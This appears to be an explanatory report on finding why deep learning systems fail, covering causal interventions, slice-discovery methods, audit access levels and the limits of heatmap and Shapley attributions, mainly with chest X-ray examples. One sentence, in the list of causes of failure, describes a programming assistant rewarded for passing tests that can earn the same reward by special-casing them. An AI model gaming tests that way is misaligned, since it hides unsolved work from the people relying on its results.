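# Finding out why a deep learning system failed: audit tools, methods and their limits

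## What would it mean to know why a deep learning system failed?

Deep learning builds software from examples rather than hand-written rules. To make a system that recognises pneumonia on chest X-rays, developers collect many X-rays labelled with the diagnosis, and a training procedure adjusts a large mathematical function until its answers mostly match the labels. The function is a neural network, made up of layers of simple units that each combine numbers from the previous layer and pass on a result. Such networks now analyse medical scans, help to drive cars and produce the text of chatbots. They also fail, which means here that they give an output that is wrong or unwanted by some stated standard, on one input or on a group of inputs.

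When a deep learning system fails, many tools offer an explanation, meaning a statement or picture presented as the reason for the output. An explanation can look convincing and still be false. Showing by experiment what caused the failure is a separate and usually harder task.

### How a network gets its behaviour

Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used a network with 6,963,081 adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards. Nobody sets these numbers by hand. Training begins with a measure of error, the loss. If a film shows pneumonia and the network gives pneumonia a probability of 0.9, the usual loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11; if the network gives it only 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The training procedure averages this over n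 examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ loss(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for all the weights together, xᵢ for a film, yᵢ for its label and f_θ(xᵢ) for the network's answer. An algorithm then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower L, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ)

The symbol ∇L(θ) stands for the list of those slopes, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The procedure repeats the step many thousands of times. Neither formula refers to lungs, so the procedure can learn any pattern in the films that lowers the loss, whether or not a doctor would accept it.

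After training on a very large body of text, language models go through a further stage. The model produces answers, and people, another model or an automatic check give each one a score, called the reward. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from training after the first stage and from extra computation at the time of use.

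### Why debugging does not end at a faulty line

A programmer debugs an ordinary program by reproducing the failure, stepping through the code, and finding the instruction that doesn't do what its writer intended. In a trained network, every multiplication and addition can work as intended and the output can still be wrong. The network's behaviour comes from its weights, and no single weight is a rule that someone wrote.

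Some failures do come from code. In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) distinguish the failure, which people observe, from the bug that causes it, and they divide bugs into implementation bugs and configuration bugs. An implementation bug is a mistake in coding the plan, such as converting images into the wrong format. A configuration bug is a flaw in the plan itself, such as too small a dataset or an unsuitable network design. Developers can seldom tell from the symptoms which kind they have. A software-engineering group points out in *Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026) that accuracy may stall because of a badly set learning rate, a layer that has stopped passing signals, data on the wrong scale or a loss that does not suit the task.

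Even a fault in the training program may not have a single correct location. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) tested four tools on real and artificial faults. When the tools were scored against the one known repair for each fault, the best average recall (the share of true fault locations that a tool found) was 0.31, and the best average precision (the share of its reports that were right) was 0.23. But different patches could fix the same fault, so some answers marked wrong may have been right. The follow-up, *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025), found alternative patches that worked as well as the known repair and a few that worked better.

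### Where a cause can lie

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, sorted faults by their source into the training data, the model's weights and the input at the time of use. Their scheme covers classifiers trained on labelled examples. Systems in service, and systems trained on rewards, need a longer list:

- The input. A film may be blurred, or of a kind the network has never met.
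- The training examples. Labels may be wrong, or the data may contain a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which every bird appears against blue sky, so that a network can come to treat sky as the mark of a bird.
- The loss or reward. A programming assistant that earns its reward whenever the tests pass earns just as much for special-casing the tests as for solving the problem.
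- The learned weights. A slip in the code can reset some of them to their untrained values, and even sound training can leave behind an internal computation that misfires on rare inputs.
- A change between training and use. A clinic buys a scanner from another maker, or a disease becomes more common.
- The software around the model. This includes the code that resizes the image beforehand, the filters that screen the output, and the tools a language model can call.

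These places are often part of one causal chain. A spurious signal in the data shapes the weights, the weights respond to that signal in a new input, and the system gives the wrong diagnosis. So an investigator who has found one true cause may still have others to find.

### What makes something a cause

Low air pressure causes both storms and falling barometer readings, so a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. Pushing the needle down by hand does not change the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses this case to distinguish observing a value from setting it. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(storm | needle low) is higher than P(storm), while P(storm | do(needle low)) equals P(storm). The "do" marks an intervention, which is a deliberate change to one thing while the rest stays fixed.

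The experimental change must be the only thing that sets the factor being tested, must affect the outcome only through that factor, must not come from something that separately affects the outcome, and must leave the outcome's other causes unchanged. Giving a patient a pill can break the second condition, since being treated may help even when the drug does nothing. As a working definition, an established cause of a network's failure is a factor that an experiment has shown to change the failure when that factor alone changes.

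Changing only one thing in an image is harder than it sounds. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) studied a unit in an image network that sets how much weight each patch of a picture gets. On 123 of 200 chest X-rays, the unit gave more weight to the top-left corner, where hospital systems print text, than to the lungs. When they covered the corner with a flat grey square, its weight rose because the square stood out. They then filled the corner with texture copied from its surroundings, and its weight fell in 158 of the 200 X-rays.

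That establishes that the text affects where the unit points, but not that it causes wrong diagnoses. Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched the unit off in a diagnostic classifier, and the predicted label changed in 4.9% of the films where the unit had favoured the corner and in 5.2% of the others. They conclude that other parts of the network carry the same signal, but the numbers fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that the text hardly affects the diagnosis. Deciding between the two requires removing the text and measuring the change in the diagnosis rather than in the unit.

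### One error and a pattern of errors

More than three thousand women in the United States sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, use the suit to distinguish two claims. The plaintiffs had to prove first that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then that it had caused theirs. The court found the first claim unproven at the lower doses and open to consideration only at the highest, and it found the second unproven in the individual cases it examined. Proving the first would not have proved the second, because some people who take a drug and fall ill would have fallen ill anyway. *Probability of Root Cause* (2026) makes the same point about diet, which can raise blood pressure across a population without being the reason for one person's high reading.

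Explaining a pattern in a network's errors is likewise different from explaining a single error. Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia using sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospital systems. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and varied only how the cases were split between the two systems. They scored each network by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With equal rates in both systems, a network scored 0.739 on new films from those systems and 0.732 on films from a third. With rates of 9.9% in one and 0.1% in the other, a network scored 0.899 on new films from those systems but 0.641 on films from the third. The imbalance caused the drop at the third system. The experiment does not show why a network misread any one film, because a network trained on the balanced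 set might have misread it too.

In a single case, the court cannot rerun a patient's life without the drug, but an auditor can run the same network on the same film with one detail altered and compare the two outputs. If the system has randomness in it, the auditor needs many runs of each version. Testing for causes in the training data is closer to the medical situation. It requires retraining, which costs money, and the auditor has to compare groups of runs because two runs on identical data can give somewhat different networks.

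### A misread X-ray with three true answers

In an invented case, two hospitals, North and South, each supply 1,000 chest X-rays to train a network to detect pneumonia. Every X-ray has a tag in the corner with the hospital's initial. North treats sicker patients, so 900 of its X-rays show pneumonia, compared with 100 of South's. The test X-rays come from the same hospitals in the same proportions, so a rule based only on the initial would be right 90% of the time. The network scores 92% and goes into service. It then labels a healthy North patient's X-ray as pneumonia.

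"The tag" is one true answer, because when an auditor paints it out and leaves the rest of the film alone, the output changes to "healthy". The hospital can act on this immediately by masking the corner of every film, but that may not be enough. In the real data of Zech and colleagues, most regions of a film from one hospital system were each enough to identify that system with at least 95% certainty, whether or not they contained a tag. Audits can also face overdetermination, where a film contains two clues that are each enough to produce the output, so erasing only one doesn't change it.

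An equally true answer is that the training set paired tags with one diagnosis. This can be tested by retraining on films in which pneumonia is equally common at both hospitals and checking whether the new networks still rely on the initial. The repair is to collect new data or rebalance the existing data, then train a new model. This is slower and more expensive than masking the tag, but it also deals with clues that nobody has noticed.

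The third answer, "a test set with no untagged images", explains why the model was released, not why it failed on this patient's film. Adding untagged films to the test would not have changed the model's weights or its output for this film. It would have changed the decision to release the model if the score had dropped from 92% to, say, 70% without the tags. Unless the test is fixed, the next model can pass in the same way. Real test sets have hidden such drops in performance. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites an earlier result by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues on a network for detecting collapsed lungs. The network's AUC was 0.940 on films that showed a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition, but 0.770 on films without one, even though patients who have no drain yet most need the diagnosis.

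A request for the cause of a deep learning system's failure is incomplete until it specifies which effect to explain, whether that is a single output, a recurring behavior of the network, or the release of a faulty model.

### Audits and what auditors can see

An audit is a structured examination of a system's behaviour, by its developer or by outsiders. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the word more narrowly in *Frontier AI Auditing*. For the most capable systems, they reserve it for examinations by third parties with deep access to non-public information, who both check whether a company's specific claims are true and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They also warn that models and the software around them change so often that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, which is a reason to record exactly which version failed.

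What an auditor can establish depends heavily on the kind of access they have, as the X-ray case shows. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it could reveal about the misread film |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only ("black-box") | Submits inputs and sees the results | Painting out the tag changes the diagnosis |
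| Internals ("white-box") | Weights, the values units pass on, and the means to alter or retrain the model | Which parts of the network carry the tag's influence |
| Training data and records ("outside-the-box") | Datasets, code, documentation, the developer's own test results | North's tag went with pneumonia in training, and every test film had a tag |

Some arrangements fall between the first two rows, such as access to the probabilities behind each answer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that access to internals does not normally include the training data. The same paper defends outputs-only access as the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system. Casper and colleagues do not dispute that outputs-only access is useful, but they object that it misses rare failures and gives little help in tracing a fault to its source.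 Records can show that the tag and the diagnosis went together in training, but it takes retraining to show that the pairing produced the habit. How much access outsiders get after a real incident depends on law and bargaining as well as method.

People with good access to a model may still not look for its failures. Balayn and colleagues gave 18 practitioners a hypothetical image model and asked them to decide whether it was ready for use. The practitioners overlooked certain types of failure and bug, and generally did not use the tools researchers had built for finding them.

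This report follows the search for a cause, starting with the kinds of input on which a model fails. It then covers heatmaps, experiments on the input, training examples, rewards and software faults, the parts inside the network, and the transcripts of language models. The later sections cover how well auditors have found faults that researchers planted, the standard an explanation must meet to count as an established cause, what outside investigators need after an incident, and the conclusions that the evidence supports.

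## On which kinds of input does the model fail?

A single error is often part of a wider pattern. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5 whether London or Montreal is further north, and it wrongly answered Montreal. It also answered that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south, although Paris is slightly further north. The model may be treating colder cities as further north. If so, an auditor who knows the pattern can predict errors that nobody has seen yet.

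A slice is a group of inputs that share a property a person can describe, such as photographs taken in snow. An error slice is one on which the model does clearly worse than it does elsewhere. If the dataset records the property, an auditor can find error slices simply by comparing error rates for each hospital, age group or camera. But many properties that matter go unrecorded. One example is the network that did worse on collapsed lungs without a chest drain, since the label on an X-ray may give the diagnosis without mentioning drains. Slice discovery is the search for error slices when nobody has labelled the property.

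### How Domino groups errors

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that researchers still compare newer methods against. It needs the inputs, the correct labels and the model's answers, but no access to the model's internals. One example in the paper is a classifier that should detect birds but also reports a bird in images of empty sky.

Domino first uses CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, to turn every picture into an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers, and similar pictures have similar embeddings. CLIP embeds text in the same space, so the phrase "a blue sky" lies near pictures of blue skies.

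The second step sorts the pictures into groups with a mixture model. This assumes that each picture belongs to one of several hidden groups, and that each group has its own region of the embedding space, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predicted labels. Domino looks for the groups that make the observed data most probable, by maximising

ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

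Here Sⱼ stands for membership of group j, zᵢ for the embedding of picture i, yᵢ for its true label and ŷᵢ for the classifier's prediction. The exponent γ sets how much the labels count. At γ = 0 both label terms equal 1, so the method groups pictures by content alone. A larger γ favours groups in which the classifier makes one kind of mistake, such as labelling empty skies "bird".

In the third step, Domino describes each group in words. It averages the group's embeddings and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. For the empty skies, this removes what is typical of birdless pictures and leaves what distinguishes these. Domino then compares the result with thousands of candidate phrases and returns the closest match.

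Eyuboglu and colleagues scored Domino on models whose weak spots they already knew. They made 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with a real or simulated classifier that did worse on a known group of inputs. Domino recovered the known group in 36% of the cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, it ranked the group's correct name, or a synonym, first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on why the classifier did badly. When the reason was a spurious signal, the much cruder method of sorting photographs by true and predicted label beat Domino's clustering.

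Newer methods do somewhat better on the same benchmark. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) looked at the ten pictures that each method ranked highest in its group. Between 36% and 53% of Domino's top ten belonged to the known slice, depending on the type of slice. The paper's own method, which searches directly for high-error pictures that are close neighbours of one another, reached 47% to 61%. Other methods group errors by the training examples that most influenced them.

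### What people conclude from a group of pictures

Recovering a group is useful only if the auditor draws the right conclusion from it. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with 15 computer science students who had some training in machine learning. The model was a network that detects objects in everyday photographs. The researchers ran Domino and a similar clustering method, PlaneSpot, on photographs of five kinds of object, including trains and broccoli, and took 20 groups from each method. For comparison, they made 20 more groups by picking the model's errors at random.

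Each student saw 20 photographs from each of 12 groups and wrote down the kind of photograph on which the model seemed to do badly. This produced 180 hypotheses. To check one, such as "the model misses broccoli on pizza", Johnson and colleagues gathered up to 40 photographs that fitted the description, whether or not the model had got them right. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on that object in general. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses, and 70 of those were correct.

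| Source of the group | Hypotheses that were correct | Photographs that fitted the student's description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Students found the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than the random errors, and significantly more photographs fitted their descriptions. However, only Domino led to a significantly higher share of correct hypotheses than the random errors did, so the study does not establish whether PlaneSpot helped students reach correct ones.

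Researchers had often judged slice discovery methods by how coherent their groups looked, meaning how many photographs in a group fitted one description. In this study, coherence did not predict whether the hypothesis was correct. Among the Domino and PlaneSpot groups, the correlation between the number of fitting photographs and correctness was 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted the description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall.

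Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the methods look for errors. Suppose a model misses 100 of the 500 photographs of stop signs in snow in a dataset, the same 20% rate as in clear weather. A method that searches for high-error groups can return 20 snowy photographs, 18 of which the model missed. "Stop signs in snow" describes all 20, but the model is no worse in snow than in clear weather. A company that acted on the hypothesis that snow causes the errors might spend months collecting winter photographs for nothing.

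The students also described the same pictures differently. Three students saw each group, and they all gave the same description for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups and three different descriptions for 30%. Because they disagreed so often, one person's description of a group is best treated as a guess that needs checking on a fair sample.

### Letting language models propose the groups

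Since 2024, several methods have used a language model to form hypotheses. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) takes the pictures of one class and compares the embeddings of those the classifier got right with the embeddings of those it got wrong. It then retrieves the sentences from radiology reports or captions that best match the difference. For collapsed lungs, the retrieved sentences repeatedly mentioned chest tubes. From these sentences alone, without the pictures, a language model generated the hypothesis that the classifier does worse when there is no tube. The program tested this by measuring the error rate on pictures that seemed to have no tube.

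*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) starts from image properties instead of errors. A GPT model lists attributes that might matter, such as pose, background or lighting, and tags every image with a value for each. The program then measures accuracy for each combination of tags that covers at least ten images. With 20 attributes of four values each, the possible combinations include 80 single tags, 3,040 pairs and 72,960 triples. Chen and colleagues found about 500 error slices in CLIP alone, used as an image classifier.

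Tags also describe some failures poorly. For example, "bicycle" and "partly hidden" do not specify that a person is blocking the view of the bicycle. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses whole hypotheses, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", to describe failures in systems that locate objects in pictures. A language model writes the hypotheses, and a second model, which handles both images and text, scores how well each object fits them. The program keeps a hypothesis if errors become more common as the fit improves. It kept "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" and rejected "very distant cars", where the errors showed no steady trend.

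On a benchmark with expert-defined error slices, 74% of GH-ESD's 102 hypotheses matched a real slice, and together they covered 90% of the slices. HiBug2 produced 3,666 tag combinations, of which 36% matched a real slice, and covered 71% of the slices. The comparison may favor GH-ESD because Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses and judged the matches.

Finding patterns in a language model's errors has proved harder. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, used school maths problems labelled with the skill each one needs. They picked out the skills on which a model got at least a third of its answers wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. They then hid the labels, gave the errors to four discovery methods, and had a language model score from 1 to 5 how well the resulting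 descriptions matched the known skills. Most of the scores were around 3. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, giving all the errors to GPT-4o and asking what they had in common scored 3.67, while a method that clustered the errors first scored 3.13. A newer model than GPT-4o might do better.

Two recent methods work on a larger scale. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) uses a language model to sort errors into named categories, such as "Factual Error". *ProbeLLM* (2026) generates new questions to expose more errors and then clusters them. Models with higher error rates had more clusters (correlation 0.864), which *ProbeLLM* interprets as a sign of more varied failures. The number of clusters may also rise simply because there are more errors to cluster.

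Language models can also make it easier to check a hypothesis. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, give the example of a toxic-comment filter that seems to flag harmless text about Muslims. To test this, a developer needs many comments about Muslims. A search for "Muslim" or "Islam" misses comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey, but a language model can be used to check every comment for relevance.

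### Patterns that arise by chance

When many groups are tested, some will have high error rates by chance, whoever proposes them. Suppose a classifier gets 30% of all images wrong and has no weak spots. A group of ten images will still contain five or more errors about 15% of the time. A program that checks thousands of such groups will find hundreds with an error rate of 50% or more, each with a readable description.

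Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, designed a procedure called JANUS to separate such accidents from patterns worth reporting. They first tried it on 160 questions they had built, each of which asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to find a renewal code in a document full of tables. In half of the questions, one table linked a project directly to its code. In the other half, the model had to go from the project to a vendor, then to a subsidiary and then to the code. In one of these longer searches, it stopped early and gave the vendor as its answer.

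The model answered 102 questions correctly and 58 incorrectly. Of the wrong answers, 52 were among the 80 questions with a long chain of lookups and 6 among the 80 with a short one. Repantis and colleagues call the difference between the two error rates the lift:

lift = 52/80 − 6/80 = 65% − 7.5% = 57.5 percentage points

Chain length was one of ten properties they tested. Others included confusing extra rows, the position of the needed facts in the tables, and combinations of these. To avoid choosing a property whose result was large only by chance, they split the questions at random into a discovery set of 80 and a held-out set of 80.

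On the discovery set, JANUS creates decoys. It takes one of the properties, such as "long chain", and shuffles its yes and no labels among the questions. The number of yes labels stays the same, and so does the record of which questions the model got wrong. A decoy has no real connection to the errors, so any lift it shows is due to chance. Repantis and colleagues made 200 decoys and used them to estimate how many false patterns a given threshold τ would let through:

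estimated share of false patterns = (L/K) · D(τ) / max(1, R(τ))

L is the number of real properties and K the number of decoys. R(τ) and D(τ) are the numbers of real properties and decoys with a lift of at least τ in either direction. With 10 properties and 200 decoys, each decoy that passes adds 10/200, or 0.05, to the expected number of false patterns. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps the estimated share of false patterns among the passing real properties at or below 10%. If six real properties pass, at most 12 decoys can pass, since 0.05 × 12 / 6 = 0.10.

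Six properties passed, the weakest with a lift of 25 points. All six passed again when JANUS measured them on the held-out questions, where the lift had to be in the same direction and at least 10 points. The lift for long chains fell from 67 points on the discovery set to 48 on the held-out set. Five of the six properties involved long chains, so they amount to one pattern. The sixth was surprising: the model made fewer errors when the needed rows came late in the tables.

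Repantis and colleagues then applied JANUS to two public benchmarks. MuSiQue questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and LongBench v2 has multiple-choice questions about long texts. They tested 7 properties on 150 MuSiQue questions and 41 properties on 115 LongBench questions, and JANUS confirmed none of them. SliceLine, an earlier program that searches for high-error combinations, found groups that looked alarming. In one LongBench group, the model got 93% of the questions wrong, compared with 51% overall.

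Such findings fade easily. In a separate analysis of the LongBench data, 20 of 34 candidate properties had a lift of at least 10 points on the discovery set. Only one of the 20 stood out from the decoys, and its lift fell from 36 points to 5 on the held-out questions.

If JANUS finds nothing, that is weak evidence that a model has no weak spots. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of the same sizes with one real pattern planted in the data. When the pattern raised the error rate by 5 to 15 points, JANUS found it in fewer than 10% of the simulations. For JANUS to find it about 80% of the time, the pattern had to raise the error rate by 36 to 37 points in audits the size of the first two, and by 46 to 47 points in audits the size of the LongBench one. This is partly because the held-out sets are small. With 30 questions in each group and half of the answers wrong, the difference between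 the two error rates typically varies by about 13 points from sample to sample.

JANUS also had no advantage over textbook statistics. A permutation test measures how often random reshuffling would produce a lift as large as the real one, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then tightens the threshold to allow for the number of properties tested. At the same 10% setting, this combination picked the same six properties in the first audit and none on the benchmarks. It also raised fewer false alarms. When Repantis and colleagues scrambled the LongBench errors so that no real pattern could exist, JANUS still confirmed at least one property in 8.5% of runs, compared with 1.4% for the standard procedure. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 lowered the JANUS rate to 3.7%. For an auditor, the held-out check and a correction for the number of properties tested matter more than the decoys.

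Groups proposed by a language model also need to be tested on separate data, because testing a pattern on the same errors the model read to find it proves very little. Repantis and colleagues require that any errors used to form hypotheses come from outside both the discovery set and the held-out set.

### Why a confirmed slice does not give the reason

Suppose an audit confirms on fresh films that a network misses more collapsed lungs when no chest drain is visible. The network may be using the drain as a spurious signal. Alternatively, films of untreated patients may have been rare in the training data, or less accurately labelled. Eyuboglu and colleagues built their test cases around these three reasons. Chen and colleagues add a fourth, that some inputs are harder. An untreated collapse might be smaller, for example, and difficult for anyone to see. A slice discovery method could return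 the same group and description, "no chest drain", in all four cases, although each calls for a different repair. The drain could also be a stand-in for something else, such as the ward where staff took the film.

In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object that a description written by a separate language model has no connection to how the failing model reached its answers. They instead use networks that first estimate concepts a person can understand, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" in a photograph of a skin lesion, and then base the diagnosis on those estimates. An auditor can overwrite one estimate and see whether the diagnosis changes. This intervention requires a network with that design. It can show which estimate led to the wrong diagnosis, but not why the network got the estimate wrong.

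*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations for the failures of agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. A language model reads the record of a failed task and proposes the condition that triggered the error. The system then builds new tasks that keep this condition but change the subject, the data or the file format. If the error returns in at least two-thirds of them, with a minimum of three tasks, Huang and colleagues attribute it to the agent's general behaviour rather than to one awkward task. They collected 1,244 failures this way and condensed them into 536 descriptions. Human reviewers accepted 90% of the descriptions they checked.

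However, all of those new tasks contain the suspected trigger. An agent that often forgets to save its work would forget in most of them, even if the trigger had no effect. To test the trigger, the auditor needs tasks that are otherwise the same but lack the trigger. To test the effect of a chest drain or hospital tag, the auditor has to remove it from an X-ray, or change the training data and retrain the network.

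## Do heatmaps and similar explanations reveal an unknown fault?

An auditor who suspects that a network relies on a chest drain or a hospital tag can edit it out of the X-ray and run the network again. But an X-ray contains many details, and the auditor must first decide which ones to test. Feature attribution methods seem to help with this by scoring how much each part of an input contributed to the output. For images, the scores usually appear as a heatmap, with high-scoring regions in bright colours. If the hospital tag is bright and the lungs are dark, the auditor seems to have found the fault.

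Heatmaps and similar explanations have had some well-known successes. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a case in which one such method showed that an image classifier relied on snow in the background to identify wolves. It also cites several studies in which people struggled to find such signals with the same kind of tool. Much depends on whether the person looking at the heatmap already suspects a particular signal, such as snow.

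### How the methods compute their scores

The simplest method uses the gradient. If f(x) is the network's score for a class such as pneumonia, the method computes, for each pixel j, the slope

∂f/∂xⱼ

Training uses the same kind of calculation, but for the weights instead of the pixels. A large slope means a tiny change to the pixel would change the score a lot, but the slope can be close to zero even for a pixel that matters. If a tag has already pushed the pneumonia score to 0.99, making the tag slightly brighter hardly changes the score. Gradient heatmaps also tend to look speckled, so a variant called SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the image, each with random noise added.

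*Integrated gradients*, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, deals with scores that have levelled off. It starts from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It then fades in the real image and adds up the slopes along the way:

IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xⱼ dα

Here x̄ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 (all black) to 1 (the full image). The pixel scores add up to f(x) − f(x̄), a property called completeness. If the network outputs 0.05 for the black image and 0.95 for the film, the scores sum to 0.90. The scores depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel in the film always scores zero, because xⱼ − x̄ⱼ is zero, even if the network relies on that pixel being black.

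LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), needs no access to the network's internals. It makes many altered copies of the input, records the network's output for each, and fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of the features, to the results. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. The simple model's weights become the features' scores.

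Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. To apply them to a network, imagine starting with no features and adding them one at a time in a random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature arrives, taken over all possible orders:

φⱼ = Σ_T [ |T|! · (p − |T| − 1)! / p! ] · [ v(T with j) − v(T) ]

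The sum runs over every set T of features that does not include j, p is the number of features, and v(T) is the output when only the features in T are present. Shapley values are also complete. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so SHAP, a popular method, approximates the values. It usually fills in the missing features with values from training examples.

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) scores concepts instead of pixels. The user collects some images that show a concept, such as a tag, and some that do not. TCAV finds the direction in the network's internal values that best separates the two sets, then measures how often a small step in that direction would raise the score for a class. Because the user has to supply the concept, TCAV can only test for something a person has already thought of.

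### Three rules with the same scores

Suppose a network diagnoses arthritis from knee X-rays. It outputs 1 if the X-ray shows a hospital tag or a bone spur, and 0 otherwise. One patient's X-ray shows both.

The tag and the spur can be added in either order. Whichever is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. But the output is overdetermined, so painting out either feature alone leaves it at 1.

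Other rules give exactly the same scores:

| Rule | Output with both | Without the tag | Without the spur | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Each one adds a half | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

An auditor who sees only "0.5 and 0.5" cannot tell which rule the network follows, so they cannot predict what will happen when the hospital masks its tags.

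The other methods don't solve the problem. We can write the "either" rule as a smooth function, f = t + b − t·b, where t is the tag and b the bone spur. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero again gives 0.5 to each. The plain gradient at this patient's film is zero for both, which is correct for small changes. But an auditor might conclude that the tag is harmless, even though the tag alone would make the model diagnose arthritis in a healthy knee. LIME gives each feature 0.5 if it weights all four combinations equally, and its scores get closer to zero as it gives more weight to copies near the original.

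These numbers are all calculated correctly. A Shapley value of 0.5 reasonably splits credit between two features that are each sufficient, but it doesn't predict what happens when one of them disappears.

### What the scores cannot settle

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers every method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

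A hypothetical loan model gives a 0.2 chance of approval to a reference applicant with no savings, and 0.6 to an otherwise identical applicant with £10,000. Because only their savings differ, a complete method that uses the reference applicant as its baseline attributes the whole difference, +0.4, to savings. Models A and B both fit this description. In model A, the chance rises steadily with savings. In model B, it peaks at 0.7 for £8,000, then falls to 0.6 at £10,000 and 0.5 at £12,000. Savings score +0.4 in both, but saving more would raise the applicant's chance under model A and lower it under model B.

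The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its present value, and the baseline must include values outside the range the auditor is asking about, as the black image used with integrated gradients normally does. Second, the family of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a wide choice of behaviours further away, as neural networks of moderate size are. Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model in the family has both. So two models can differ in exactly the respect the auditor cares about and still have the same score.

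They state the consequence in the language of statistical tests. Suppose an auditor uses a feature's score to decide whether a model reacts to a watermark. Sensitivity is the chance of a correct "yes" for the least favourable model that does react, and specificity is the chance of a correct "no" for the least favourable model that does not. For any decision rule based only on the score,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

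Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, so the rule has no guaranteed advantage over a coin.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that the scores mislead on every real network. All the common methods work on models that just add up their features, and the plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. An auditor can also use information other than the scores, most directly by changing the feature and looking at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, whether a model reacts to a ten-pixel watermark, provided that the output cannot change too abruptly.

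To test the scores in practice, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables of facts (on credit applicants or wines, for example) and three were collections of small images. The researchers used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They then checked each prediction by changing the feature and rerunning the network. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the images. A "feature" in the image tests was a single pixel, whereas auditors look at whole regions of a heatmap, so the image results have little bearing on whether a heatmap can reveal a tag made up of hundreds of pixels.

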